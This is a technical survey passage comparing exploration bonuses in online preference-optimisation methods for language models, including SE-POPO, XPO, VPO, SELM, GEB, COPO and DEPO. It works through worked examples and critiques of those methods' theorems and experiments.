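Here y comes from the model being trained and y′ from the comparison sampler. The responses y don't need labels, but the model has to generate new ones throughout training as its parameters change. Chen and colleagues found this extremely slow with the software and hardware they had. They also tried reusing responses from the sampler, weighting each by how much more likely the current model was to generate it than the sampler was. These weights were unstable, and performance was very poor.

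They therefore dropped the part of the bonus that depends on y:

loss = (sum of the DPO losses of all pairs) − α · E[ σ( −β log[ π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x) ] ) ]

By Lemma 4.7, the full and shortened bonuses differ, for any candidate reward function, by at most β/2 times the KL divergence from the reference model to a model that always writes the response with the highest reward under that function. This divergence equals log(1/p), where p is the probability that the reference model writes that response. Half of the bound accounts for dropping the implicit reward, which is between 0 and β·log(1/p). Because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, dropping this reward changes the bonus by at most (β/4)·log(1/p). The other half accounts for the difference between always writing the top response and following the KL-regularised optimum.

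In the two-response construction with β = 0.02, where A has a probability of 1 in 518, the optimal model has a full bonus of 0.622 and a shortened bonus of 0.593. The difference of 0.03 is within the lemma's limit of 0.06. Both bonuses are 0.5 for the reference model, so the shortened bonus still breaks the tie in favour of the optimal model.

The lemma guarantees very little at the β used in the experiments. If β = 0.1 and the best response has a probability of one in a million, the lemma allows a difference of 0.69 between two quantities that both lie between 0 and 1. A particular text of several hundred words is usually much less probable than that, and the limit then exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the difference. The shortened bonus may still be a good approximation at β = 0.1, but the lemma does not show this.

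The shortened loss is very close to XPO's. Both lower the probability of the comparison sampler's responses. For small changes in log-probability, the new term acts like XPO's with a weight of αβ/4. Its effect weakens as a response becomes less likely. At β = 0.1, it is a fifth weaker once the log-probability has fallen by 10, and less than half its original strength after a fall of 20. The term also can't exceed α, so this loss, unlike VPO's, cannot fall without limit.

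In the first round of their experiments, Chen and colleagues set α to 0.1 for SE-POPO and 0.001 for XPO. Since 0.1 × 0.1 / 4 is 0.0025, SE-POPO's initial push was 2.5 times as strong as XPO's. They halved both values in the second round, which kept the ratio the same, and set both to zero in the third. Any difference between the two methods in these runs may therefore come partly from the bonus being stronger, and not only from its new shape.

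### Reference model or current model?

Xie and colleagues show in Proposition 2.1 that drawing both responses from the current model can fail when β is small. Chen and colleagues argue that drawing one response from the reference model, as XPO does, wastes labels once the current model has improved.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In the construction behind the proposition, online DPO would fail in the same way if the second response in each pair always came from the reference model. The proposition therefore supports deliberate exploration, but not any particular way of sampling the second response.

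Drawing the second response from the reference model also helps correct an optimistic guess that was wrong. Suppose the bonus has led the learner to a model that almost always writes A, but A's true reward is 0. If the second response comes from the reference model, raters compare A with B and reject A. If both responses come from the current model, raters compare A with A, and the learner gets no information from the labels. At β = 0.02, a model that is optimal for the mistaken reward writes B about once in 140 million samples. The mistake could last that many samples if the bonus always lowers the probability of B, as in VPO's theory when π_cal is the reference model.

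A comparison sampler has to keep producing ordinary responses against which the learner can check its optimistic guesses, and it has to be good enough that the outcomes of the comparisons aren't predictable. When β is small, drawing both responses from the current model can fail to supply those ordinary responses. When the reward range is large, a fixed reference model is too weak to keep the outcomes uncertain. SE-POPO's theory deals with both problems by freezing each sampler for a whole run and then replacing it with a better one. Its proof, like XPO's, needs the sampler to stay fixed within a run.

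| Where the second response comes from | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model | XPO in theory, greedy sampling | Labels become predictable as the current model improves |
| The current model | Online DPO, VPO | The two responses may be of the same kind, so some mistakes go unchecked |
| The previous round's model | The optimistic algorithm of Wu, Shi and colleagues | The guarantee covers only rewards between 0 and 1 and relies on explicit uncertainty estimates |
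| The output of the previous run, then frozen | SE-POPO in theory | Needs about R_max separate runs |

There is little benefit in replacing the sampler very often. At a gap of 1, where the current model wins 73% of comparisons, estimating a difference takes only about a quarter more labels than at a gap of 0. A practitioner could therefore keep the same sampler until the current model wins about three-quarters of comparisons against it.

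In theory, a sampler much better than the current model is not a problem. The current model's responses lose nearly every comparison, which is enough for the learner to abandon them. In practice, though, a network improves in small steps, and if its responses are always labeled worse, the labels don't show which of its poor responses are the least poor.

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used three large rounds rather than long runs with a frozen sampler. They drew both responses from the current model in each round and replaced the reference model after every round. This resembles three very short runs of POPO, each with a new sampler. These experiments don't test the claim that SE-POPO can handle large reward ranges with a polynomial number of comparisons.

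### The sampler ablation

Chen and colleagues tested the choice of sampler separately, using iterative DPO without any bonus. In one version, both responses came from the current model. In the other, one came from the current model and one from the initial model. They measured how often each trained model beat the initial model, and the average score the reward model gave its responses.

| Second response from | Round | Win rate against the initial model | Average reward |
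|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2 | 86.95% | −3.35 |
| Initial model | 2 | 86.83% | −4.09 |
| Current model | 3 | 91.24% | −0.02 |
| Initial model | 3 | 89.44% | −2.63 |

The table above swaps the preprint's two average rewards for round 3, which are almost certainly printed the wrong way round. As printed, they would make the initial model the better sampler by a wide margin. However, the preprint's main results give −0.02 as the third-round average reward of iterative DPO with both responses from the current model. The text also describes the rewards as relatively unchanged between rounds 2 and 3 when the second response came from the initial model, and as changing more when both came from the current model.

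With that correction, drawing both responses from the current model gave an average reward that was 0.74 higher after two rounds and 2.61 higher after three. The win rates differ by less than 2 points, but win rates against a weak opponent are a poor measure of progress, and poor training labels, because most responses already win and further improvement barely changes the result.

Chen and colleagues take the result as support for their argument that comparisons with the reference model carry too little information. Another, simpler explanation is that sampling both responses from the current model produces better chosen responses. The chosen response is then the better of two samples, whereas when one response comes from a much weaker model, the chosen response is usually the current model's only sample. If quality follows a bell curve, the better of two samples is on average 0.56 standard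 deviations above a single one. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters far more than that of the rejected one, so this difference alone could account for much of the gap. Giving the second version two samples from the current model, and pairing the better one with a response from the initial model, would help separate the two explanations.

The ablation also has little bearing on the case for the reference model. It used a supervised fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model that could already answer ordinary prompts reasonably well, and for chat training of this kind it favours drawing both responses from the current model. Doing so risks comparing one bad kind of response only with itself when β is small and a bonus is strong enough to change what the model writes. The ablation's runs did not use a small β, and they included no bonus that could lead training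 to an optimistic mistake.

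## Does the extra term favour novel responses?

VPO, SELM and XPO all lower the probability of ordinary responses, expecting novel ones to become more likely. In a 2025 paper, published at ICLR 2026, Li and colleagues argue that the bonus behind these methods does not produce optimism and can even favour responses the reference model already writes often. Their central lemma is correct, but it concerns a bonus without the step VPO and SELM use to remove the ambiguity in the rewards. With that step, the most optimistic model does favour rare responses. Whether gradient training reaches that model is a separate question and harder to answer.

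### A condition for optimism

Li and colleagues begin with a test that any exploration bonus should pass. Let B be the bonus, and let π_s be the distribution of all responses sampled in the rounds so far. They require

∂/∂π_s(y | x) [ ∂B / ∂π(y | x) ] < 0

The expression in brackets shows how the bonus pushes the probability of response y up or down. The condition requires this effect to be more favourable for responses that earlier models generated less often. Li and colleagues use the reference model π_ref in place of π_s, which cannot be computed exactly, so a response counts as novel if it has low probability under π_ref.

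They apply the test to J*(r), the highest value any model can achieve if r is the true reward. Lemma 3.1 states that under a KL penalty, adding this bonus to the reward-fitting loss leaves the resulting set of policies unchanged. The proof is short. The formula for the optimal model gives

J*(r) = β log E[ exp( r(x, y) / β ) ], with y drawn from π_ref

If r is the implicit reward, exp(r/β) equals π/π_ref. Its average under π_ref is the sum of π over all responses, which is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The bonus is therefore zero for every model, and only the DPO loss remains.

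### The constant behind the lemma

For one prompt, the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) gives the true reward r only up to a constant c. Substituting r = β log(π/π_ref) + c gives J*(r) = c. The labels depend on π but not on c, so a bonus that depends only on c can't affect the model. Cen and colleagues introduced the calibration distribution because of this ambiguity in the reward.

What the bonus does depends on how a method fixes c:

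| How the method fixes c | The bonus J* in terms of the model | What the bonus favours |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0, as in Lemma 3.1 | 0 | Nothing |
| The highest reward equals a fixed ceiling | ceiling − β · (largest log-ratio between π and π_ref) | The reference model |
| The average reward under π_cal is zero, as in VPO | −β · (average log-ratio under π_cal) | Models that rarely write what π_cal writes |
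| Rewards count relative to the reference model's average, as in SELM | −β · (average log-ratio under π_ref) | Models that rarely write what π_ref writes |

The second row matches Li and colleagues' intuitive explanation of the failure. If the only constraint on rewards is a ceiling, the most optimistic belief is that every response has the highest possible reward, which makes π_ref the best model. A ceiling works well in ordinary bandit problems because the learner observes the absolute rewards of the options it has tried. But comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so optimism can raise the estimated rewards of familiar and unfamiliar responses together.

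The lemma does not apply to VPO and SELM, because raising every reward equally does not improve their objectives. It does not apply to XPO either, because XPO's argument relies on the true reward of the reference model's responses, which is fixed. Li and colleagues discuss these steps in an appendix and call them adaptations and approximations. They object that Cen and colleagues replace π_cal with rejected responses, whose average reward need not be zero. But the level of the rewards is arbitrary, so it can be set to make this average zero. The difficulty is instead that the set of rejected responses changes during training.

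Li and colleagues also count the losses that these methods implement as special cases of their framework, the general exploratory bonus (GEB). SELM and XPO meet the condition because their push on a response, −π_ref/π, becomes more negative as π_ref grows. For VPO the push is −π_cal/π. If π_cal doesn't depend on π_ref, the derivative in the condition is zero, so VPO meets the condition only when π_cal is the reference model or closely follows it.

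Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the calibrated bonus does make VPO optimistic. Among the reward functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one, VPO in effect picks the one that predicts the largest gain over π_cal. The resulting model favours responses whose advantage over π_cal is large or uncertain.

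They also prove that this can fail badly. In their example, one response has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. The reference model writes each a third of the time, and π_cal mostly writes the good one. If the good response is missing from the first pair, its reward relative to the others stays unknown, so the bonus favours the two bad responses, which π_cal rarely writes. The model then almost stops writing the good one, and the later pairs compare the bad responses with each other, which doesn't show that the good one is better. When the upper limit on rewards is ten times β, VPO has at least a 16% chance of staying at least 1/2 short of the optimum for about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan therefore replace π_cal with the current model in every round, and draw each pair from the two most recent models.

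### Penalties other than KL

Li and colleagues extend the critique to other measures of distance from the reference model. They write the penalty as an average of f(π/π_ref) under π_ref, where f is convex. The α-divergences are one family of this form, and they include the KL divergence used so far, the Hellinger distance, and the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of π and π_ref.

For forward KL, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) under the reference model, up to constants. This is SELM's term with the opposite sign, and it is largest when π equals π_ref, so maximising it pulls the model back towards the reference model. The bonus has the same effect under the Hellinger distance. The uncalibrated bonus is therefore harmful under both penalties, whereas it has no effect under KL.

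Theorem 3.3 makes a similar claim for any f for which u·f″(u) is monotone. The proof shows that π_ref is a stationary point of the bonus, but not that it is a maximum. For the Pearson χ² divergence, one of Li and colleagues' examples, π_ref is a minimum. The bonus in that case equals the χ² divergence, so maximising the bonus pushes the model away from π_ref.

All of these results again leave out the constant. If a method measures rewards relative to the reference model's average, as SELM does, the reference model has an average reward of zero and incurs no penalty. Its value is therefore zero, so J*(r) can't be negative, and it equals zero only if no model does better than π_ref. A larger J* therefore always requires a model different from π_ref, whichever of these penalties is used. SELM's adaptation generalises beyond KL in principle, although Li and colleagues state that it doesn't, but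 the resulting formula is less practical. For forward KL, it contains the average of π_ref/π, which can be enormous for long texts.

The critique therefore refutes using the plain formula J*(r) as a bonus for preference data, but not VPO, SELM or XPO, whose losses Li and colleagues themselves describe as effective in practice.

### Three responses

This small example, which does not come from any of the papers, shows what calibrated optimism favours. Suppose the reference model writes three responses with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The labels show that the first two are equally good, but nobody has compared the third with anything. Let β = 0.1 and π_cal = π_ref, and consider two reward functions that fit the labels equally well. One gives the third response a reward of +1 and the other gives it −1. Calibration then sets the reward of each of the first two responses to about −0.01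 under the first function and +0.01 under the second.

| Reward of the third response | How often the optimal model writes it | J* |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 99.6% of the time | 0.54 |
| −1 | Once in 2.4 million samples | 0.009 |

An optimistic learner picks the first reward function and generates the rare response in the next round. Without calibration, adding 0.54 to every reward in the second row would reverse this ranking, so the choice would be arbitrary.

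The labels also limit the optimism. Suppose raters start comparing the third response with the first, and the two are equally good. Each comparison worsens the fit between the belief in +1 and the labels by about 0.12 on average. The bonus favours that belief by 0.54·α, so the learner abandons it after about 4.4·α comparisons, or 44 if α = 10. As in reward-biased estimation generally, uncertainty is reflected in the losses on past pairs, not in the bonus itself.

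### What gradient training does with the bonus

The learner in this example compares complete reward functions and jumps to the better one, whereas a language model starts at π_ref and moves in small steps. The exact gradient of the bonus is zero at π_ref, as with SELM's term. Once training starts to move the model, the bonus amplifies any such movement.

Let q be the current probability of the third response, and let the first two keep their ratio of ten to one. The bonus pushes the log-odds of the third response with a strength proportional to q − 0.01, so it raises q further when q is above 1% and lowers it further when q is below 1%. Since q − 0.01 can grow to 0.99 but never falls below −0.01, the upward push can become much stronger than the downward push. The asymmetry in J* therefore remains, but it matters only after the model has moved a long way.

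The optimism condition misses this because it compares responses that have the same probability under the current model but different probabilities under π_ref. No such pair exists at the start of training, when the current model equals π_ref. SELM's push of −π_ref/π is then −1 for all three responses, and these equal pushes cancel because the probabilities must sum to one.

In practice, training estimates the average from a finite sample, so the balance no longer holds. A single response drawn from π_ref is one of the first two 99% of the time, and lowering its probability raises the third response's score by 0.01. The other 1% of the time, the sample is the third response itself, and its score falls by 0.99. The two effects cancel on average, but SELM draws one response per prompt and uses it for the whole round. For 99% of such prompts, the rare third response gets a small upward push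 throughout the round.

Much of this effect cancels out because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose the third response is a dialogue between a teacher and a child, and dialogues make up 1% of responses to each of 20,000 prompts. The sample will contain about 200 of them, and the strong pushes against those 200 offset the weak pushes in favour of dialogues on all the other prompts. Only a kind of response that is missing from the whole sample gets a net push upwards. That push is proportional to the kind's probability, so it is weakest for the responses that ordinary sampling is least likely to find. For a kind that appears once in 268,000 samples, it is about 0.000004.

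### Where the lost probability goes

Lowering the probability of one response must raise the probability of others, and the response that gains most is usually one that was already likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) states that a gradient step that lowers the probability of one output always raises that of the most probable alternative. The less probable the lowered output was to begin with, the more probability the remaining outputs lose.

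The same three responses illustrate this. We give each response its own adjustable score, then take one gradient step of size 1 to lower the log-probability of one response.

| Response that the step lowers | First response (was 90%) | Second (was 9%) | Third (was 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88.2% | 10.7% | 1.09% |
| Second | 98.0% | 1.6% | 0.45% |
| Third | 95.6% | 4.3% | 0.16% |

Lowering the first response's probability slightly raises the third's. Lowering the second's cuts the third's by more than half, even though the step does not target the third, and nearly all the lost probability goes to the first. For small steps, a very rare response gains probability only if the response that training lowers has a higher probability than sampled responses have on average. That average is 0.82 here, and the first response is above it while the second is below.

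This matters for bonuses that use only rejected responses, as in the language-model experiments of Cen and colleagues. Once DPO has made rejected responses less likely than the average sample, reducing their probability further tends to make other rare responses less likely too, and the most common ones more likely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences and concludes that penalising unlikely sequences makes the model's distribution more concentrated. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes cases in which chosen, rejected and unrelated responses all lose probability. It proposes penalising a rejected response less strongly once it has become very unlikely.

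The table treats responses as unrelated, but a real network moves the probabilities of similar responses together. If nearly all the samples are plain paragraphs, lowering their probability may make paragraphs in general less likely, and dialogues could gain. So the squeezing effect doesn't prove that the bonus fails on language models. But nothing in the loss directs the probability towards novel responses, so the outcome depends on how the network generalises.

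### SELM's claim about unseen text

Zhang and colleagues claim that SELM is more selective than DPO about which novel responses it favours. DPO is known to make the reference model's typical responses less likely on average, because the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's responses equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative once training has changed the model. They describe DPO as indiscriminately favouring unseen text, and argue that SELM reduces this problem because its extra term lowers the probability of responses with a low implicit reward.

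Their support for this is Theorem 5.1. Take any setting ρ of the model's weights, with model π_ρ and implicit reward r_ρ = β log(π_ρ/π_ref). Define π_min as the model that makes the average implicit reward as low as possible, with a KL penalty for moving away from π_ρ. According to the theorem, SELM's extra term lowers the probability of the responses that π_min writes. But the formula for the optimal model, with the sign of the reward reversed, gives

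π_min = π_ρ · exp( −r_ρ / β ) = π_ρ · ( π_ref / π_ρ ) = π_ref

Zhang and colleagues state in their appendix proof that the lowest-reward model is the reference model for any value of ρ. The theorem is therefore circular, since it shows only that a term that lowers the probability of the reference model's responses lowers that probability.

In the three-response example, π_min is the same for both reward functions, even though they give the third response completely different rewards. It would also be the same if the weights were chosen at random. So the theorem provides no evidence that SELM can distinguish promising unseen text from bad unseen text. By the measure that Zhang and colleagues apply to DPO, SELM should make the problem worse, because its extra term directly increases KL(π_ref ‖ π).

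A weaker version of the claim holds. The exact bonus amplifies movements that have already begun, so it tends to favour unseen responses that resemble the winners and disfavour those that resemble the losers. This selectivity comes from the labels and the network's ability to generalise.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, on held-out prompts, SELM gave higher implicit rewards than DPO to both the chosen and the rejected responses in the dataset. A general shift towards text the reference model rarely writes would explain this at least as well as a preference for good text. Responses sampled from SELM also had higher implicit rewards than those sampled from DPO. If they scored each model's responses with its own implicit reward, the average is β times that model's KL divergence from the reference model, so a higher average would show that SELM had moved further from the reference model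 but would be little evidence of higher quality.

### GEB's own bonuses

Li and colleagues repair the bonus by adding a part to the reward that depends on π_ref and offsets the pull of the penalty. After simplification, the GEB bonus is

B = β · E[ u·f′(u) − f(u) ], with y drawn from π_ref

Here the function f defines the penalty, and the designer chooses the function u. If u depends only on π, it meets the optimism condition if it falls as π rises and stays above a minimum value. Li and colleagues try three choices of u, which under the KL penalty lead to average bonuses of −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π), ignoring constants, where arctanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent.

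Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee the right direction at the start of training. The table below gives the exact push on each of the three responses when the model still equals π_ref. The last column assumes each response has its own adjustable score.

| Bonus | Pushes on the first, second and third responses | Probability of the rare response |
|---|---|---|
| −log π (SELM) | −1, −1, −1 | Unchanged |
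| −π | −0.90, −0.09, −0.01 | Rises |
| 1/π | −1.1, −11, −100 | Falls |
| arctanh(1 − π) | −0.91, −0.52, −0.50 | Rises slightly |

GEB's first bonus, −π, improves on SELM's term here because it favours rare responses from the first step. Its second, 1/π, satisfies the condition but still moves probability from the rare response to the common one. Li and colleagues call this bonus a more conservative choice, which understates the problem.

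Two of the bonuses would also work poorly on complete texts if π were the probability of the whole response. A response of 300 tokens with an average probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of about 10^−90, so the bonus −π would be practically zero and 1/π would be about 10^90. Li and colleagues gave these two bonuses weights of 50 and 0.05 in a mathematics experiment, which makes sense only if the code uses some rescaled probability, such as an average per token. The third bonus, arctanh(1 − π), stays manageable because it is close to −½ log π plus a constant when π is small. For long texts it is therefore SELM's term at half strength. Under the forward KL penalty, the choice u = 1/π gives exactly −log π.

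Li and colleagues compute the bonus only on rejected responses, so that it doesn't reduce the probability of chosen ones. In all nine of their comparisons, this did better than using all responses, though sometimes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They argue that the restriction preserves optimism because rejected responses lie in low-probability regions. But the bonus lowers the probability of the responses it uses, so if rejected responses were under-explored, it would discourage exploring them, which is the opposite of optimism. There is also little reason to expect rejected responses to be unusually rare, since the same model writes both responses in each pair and the label reflects quality. A better justification is that lowering the probability of responses that have already lost a comparison does little harm.

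The bonus −π has an advantage in this setting. Its gradient with respect to a response's log-probability is proportional to the response's probability, so it shrinks as a rejected response becomes unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* recommends this kind of weakening.

### Rare does not mean uncertain

Even a bonus that reliably favoured rare responses would achieve optimism only if rare responses were the uncertain ones. Li and colleagues define their condition in terms of the responses sampled so far, then substitute π_ref for those samples. That works at the start, but later a response can be rare under π_ref even though it has been sampled many times, and a bonus based on the original reference model still treats it as new. Li and colleagues mention using intermediate versions of the model instead of π_ref, but a recent version doesn't reflect every response that earlier versions generated.

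The theoretical versions of VPO and XPO partly avoid this problem because they include the losses of all past pairs, which eventually outweigh the bonus. SELM's practical loop drops those pairs after each round, so earlier labels limit the bonus only through what the model has retained from them.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that after a few unfavourable labels, the model may quickly stop writing a kind of response that could still be valuable, and that the existing bonuses don't measure how little evidence caused it to stop. Their alternative computes the uncertainty of each pair from the comparisons already collected.

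## Measuring novelty from the data already collected

Several recent methods measure novelty in the second sense, where a response is novel if the collected comparisons provide little information about the reward of similar responses. They measure similarity using a list of numerical features for each response, usually taken from a language model's internal activations.

### Uncertainty with two features

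Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features with unknown weights. A label then depends only on ψ, the list of differences between the features of the two responses. The learner records its past comparisons in a d-by-d matrix,

V = λI + (sum of ψψᵀ over all past pairs)

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. The uncertainty about the reward gap in a new pair is proportional to

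u = √( ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ )

This number is large when few past pairs differed in the same way. UCB adds a multiple of u to the estimated gap.

For example, let the first feature be 1 if an answer is a dialogue and 0 if it is a plain paragraph, and let the second be 1 if the answer contains a concrete example and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose raters have made 3 comparisons between answers that differ only in format, and 99 between answers that differ only in whether they contain an example. With λ = 1, V has 4 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table compares three kinds of answer with a plain paragraph that has no example. The estimated gaps are made up, and u is multiplied by 1.

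| Answer | Estimated gap | u | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph with an example | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Dialogue without an example | −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Dialogue with an example | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

A greedy learner writes paragraphs with examples, while an optimistic one tries dialogues with examples.

The matrix also records which features raters have only seen together. If all 99 comparisons had been between a dialogue with an example and a paragraph without one, u would be 0.10 for that combination but 0.71 for either feature alone. Separate counts for each feature would miss this, since both would be 99.

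Each further comparison with the same ψ changes u² to u²/(1 + u²). Starting from 1, u² falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so u shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The reduction is the same whichever response wins and whether the comparison is close or lopsided, although a lopsided comparison provides much less information. The theory makes up for this with a multiplier that grows exponentially with the reward range.

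### COPO: from confidence to counts

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, turn this uncertainty into a count. Their method is called COPO (count-based online preference optimisation). They start with a confidence bonus for linear rewards, then consider the special case in which every prompt–response pair has a feature of its own. The bonus becomes 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of times the pair has appeared in the data, and the loss is

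loss = (DPO loss) − α · E[ 1/√(N(x, y) + λ) ], with y drawn from the current model

With the paper's setting of λ = 0.01, the bonus is 10 for a pair that has never appeared, about 1 for a pair seen once, and 0.1 for a pair seen a hundred times.

The step from confidence to counts is less rigorous than Bai and colleagues present it. Their bonus applies to a single response, but V contains only differences between responses, which cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards. If raters compare A with B a million times, the original formula still gives each response an uncertainty of about 0.35 at λ = 4, the value used in the regret analysis, while the count formula gives 0.001. The proof of their √T regret bound applies a lemma to single responses, but the lemma holds only for the compared differences, so the printed proof does not establish the bound.

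In Xie and colleagues' two-response example, the count bonus works better than the formula it came from. While the data contain only B, the original formula gives A and B the same uncertainty, so the KL penalty determines the choice, which is B. The count bonus favours A, which has not yet appeared in the data.

COPO's term also has an advantage over SELM's at the start of training. If each response has its own adjustable score, COPO's push on a response equals the response's probability multiplied by its bonus minus the average bonus. For three responses with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and counts of 90, 9 and 1, the push is −0.027 on the first and +0.009 on the third, whereas SELM's exact push is zero for both. But because COPO's push is proportional to probability, it is negligible for a response that the model generates once in 268,000 samples.

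### Counting text that never repeats

Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so an exact count would nearly always be zero or one. COPO estimates a count with a coin-flip network, which Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, devised for game-playing and robotics tasks. It works as follows:

1. Each time a response enters the data, flip several coins and record each result as +1 or −1.
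2. Train a small network to predict those numbers from the response's features, using squared error.
3. For any response, square the network's outputs and average them. The result estimates 1/N.

The coins are random, so the network cannot predict them. It minimizes squared error by outputting the average of the flips for inputs it cannot tell apart, and that average tends toward zero as the number of flips grows. Suppose a response appears three times, with flips of (+1, +1, −1, +1), (+1, −1, −1, −1) and (−1, +1, −1, +1). The averages are 1/3, 1/3, −1 and 1/3. The mean of their squares is 1/3, and its reciprocal is the count, three. Other flips could give a different mean, but it is 1/3 on average.

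Bai and colleagues use 20 coins, which leaves a typical error of up to about 32% in 1/N and roughly half that in the bonus. Their network maps the 4,096 numbers in a fixed language model's last hidden state to 20 outputs through a layer of 32 units. Responses with similar hidden states share part of their average, so each adds to the other's count.

If the network is linear, the expected value of step 3 is φᵀ(sum of φφᵀ)⁻¹φ, where φ is the list of features of a single response. This has the same form as u², with single responses in place of differences. Coin flips and the covariance matrix therefore compute nearly the same quantity. The network's hidden layer lets it group responses more flexibly.

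The coin-flip network's output and u differ most on highly novel responses, which are the ones that matter most. When a response has a feature that no past response has, u is at its largest, but Lobel and colleagues warn that a coin-flip network's output tends to be close to zero for very unfamiliar inputs. The response then looks as if the data already contained it many times. They correct this by adding the output of a second network with fixed random weights, scaled so that an unfamiliar input starts with a count of about one. Bai and colleagues do not mention this addition when they describe their network. Without it, COPO could give its smallest bonus to the most novel responses.

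COPO collects and ranks responses as SELM does. The coin-flip network then trains on the new responses and stays fixed while the language model trains. Each round uses new prompts, so a count above one can only come from similar responses to different prompts.

The model generates responses at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next token. Its responses don't vary by chance, and a novel response appears only if training has made each of its tokens the most probable one.

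Bai and colleagues also report that the average answer grew from 1,655 to 1,739 characters in the last round with Zephyr-7B. They suggest that the exploration term may cause this, because a longer answer can count as novel.

### DEPO: a bonus from past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues object that earlier methods define their bonuses as averages over the current model's own responses, which are hard to estimate from a limited set of past comparisons. They propose DEPO (data-dependent exploration for preference optimisation) instead.

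The objection is only partly fair. It applies to the general form in Chen and colleagues' *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, where the bonus is the value of the best model for a candidate reward function. But VPO, SELM and XPO rewrite that value as an average over a calibration distribution or the reference model, which can be estimated from ordinary samples. A stronger objection is that none of these bonuses directly measures how many labels support a low estimate.

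DEPO computes this from the pairs already collected:

1. Run each response through the frozen initial model and average the last-layer hidden states over its tokens.
2. Compress the average to 512 numbers with a fixed random projection.
3. Subtract the two responses' features to get ψ, and update V⁻¹ directly with a standard formula, so that the matrix never has to be inverted from scratch.
4. Set the bonus b for each pair to a multiple of u.

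The matrix has only about 262,000 entries, which makes explicit confidence intervals affordable, provided that 512 features are enough to describe the reward.

In theory, the exploration bonus is POPO's predicted win rate with b added to the predicted reward gap:

G = E[ σ( implicit reward of y − implicit reward of y′ + b(x, y, y′) ) ]

Here y comes from the current model and y′ from the comparison sampler. Training makes responses with a larger b more likely because they score higher. This term is also an average over the current model's own responses, so the objection applies to DEPO's theory.

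DEPO's practical loss reuses stored pairs and, like SE-POPO's, drops the implicit reward of y. This removes most of the effect of b. For a stored pair, b is a fixed number, so it affects training only through the slope of the sigmoid. That slope is steepest at zero, so at the start of training a larger b makes the gradient smaller. With the default settings, b is about 0.02 for a typical pair and changes the gradient by at most 2%. The printed loss also has a plus sign before the implicit reward of y′ where the derivation gives a minus. As printed, this term raises the probability of the sampler's responses. If the code follows the printed loss, DEPO is close to POPO with the opposite sign, and the confidence bonus has little to do with its results.

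Zhang, Tang and colleagues report that DEPO's pairs cover the feature space more evenly than plain DPO's. The effective dimension, which measures how many directions the feature differences spread over, was 81% of the maximum for DEPO and 73% for DPO. They also report that the ten strongest directions accounted for 59% of the variation for DEPO and 69% for DPO. The two sets of figures are incompatible. If ten directions account for 69% of the variation, the effective dimension is at most 21 by the paper's definition, or 4% of the maximum of 512.

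### DEPO's regret bound

The regret bound covers the theoretical version and measures preference regret, the shortfall in win rate against the sampler. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it has one term proportional to √T·log|R|, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and a second term for the cost of exploration. In general, the second term is

e^O(S) · d · √T

where S limits the size of the reward weights. If the task is diverse, the second term becomes

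e^O(S) · √d · ( √(T/γ) + 1/γ² )

Diversity means that in every round, the expected squared difference between the two responses is at least γ in every direction of the feature space. Zhang, Tang and colleagues argue that the bound therefore adapts to the data and can be tighter than the worst case.

Under the paper's own assumptions, the bound of √(dT/γ) can't improve on the general bound of d√T, apart from logarithmic factors. The paper assumes that ψ has a length of at most 1, so its expected squared differences in d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and γ can't exceed 1/d. At γ = 1/d the two bounds are equal, and for any smaller γ, √(dT/γ) is larger. The theorem shows that regret grows with √T, but not that diverse data reduce it below the worst-case rate.

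### Uncertain rewards and uncertain costs

In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues put the confidence bonus inside the DPO loss. Their method, O-PD-DPO, is designed to achieve high reward while keeping the average level of an unwanted quality, such as harmfulness, below a limit. Raters separately label which response is better and which has more of the unwanted quality.

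In the reward stage, the loss subtracts a bonus from each response's implicit reward before comparing the two. To fit the labels, the implicit reward must therefore equal the estimated reward plus the bonus. Suppose A's estimated reward is 0.5 higher than B's, and the bonuses are 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. The gap between their implicit rewards is then 0.7, so at β = 0.1 training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^7, instead of e^5 without the bonuses. Unlike DEPO's practical loss, this loss adds the full bonus to the model's implicit reward.

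The second stage subtracts a bonus from the estimated cost, so the learner treats uncertain responses as having high reward and low cost. In a safety application, it will by design generate some responses whose harmfulness is unknown. Wei and colleagues explain that earlier exploration terms do not apply to this problem because the optimal model must balance reward against cost instead of maximising a single objective.

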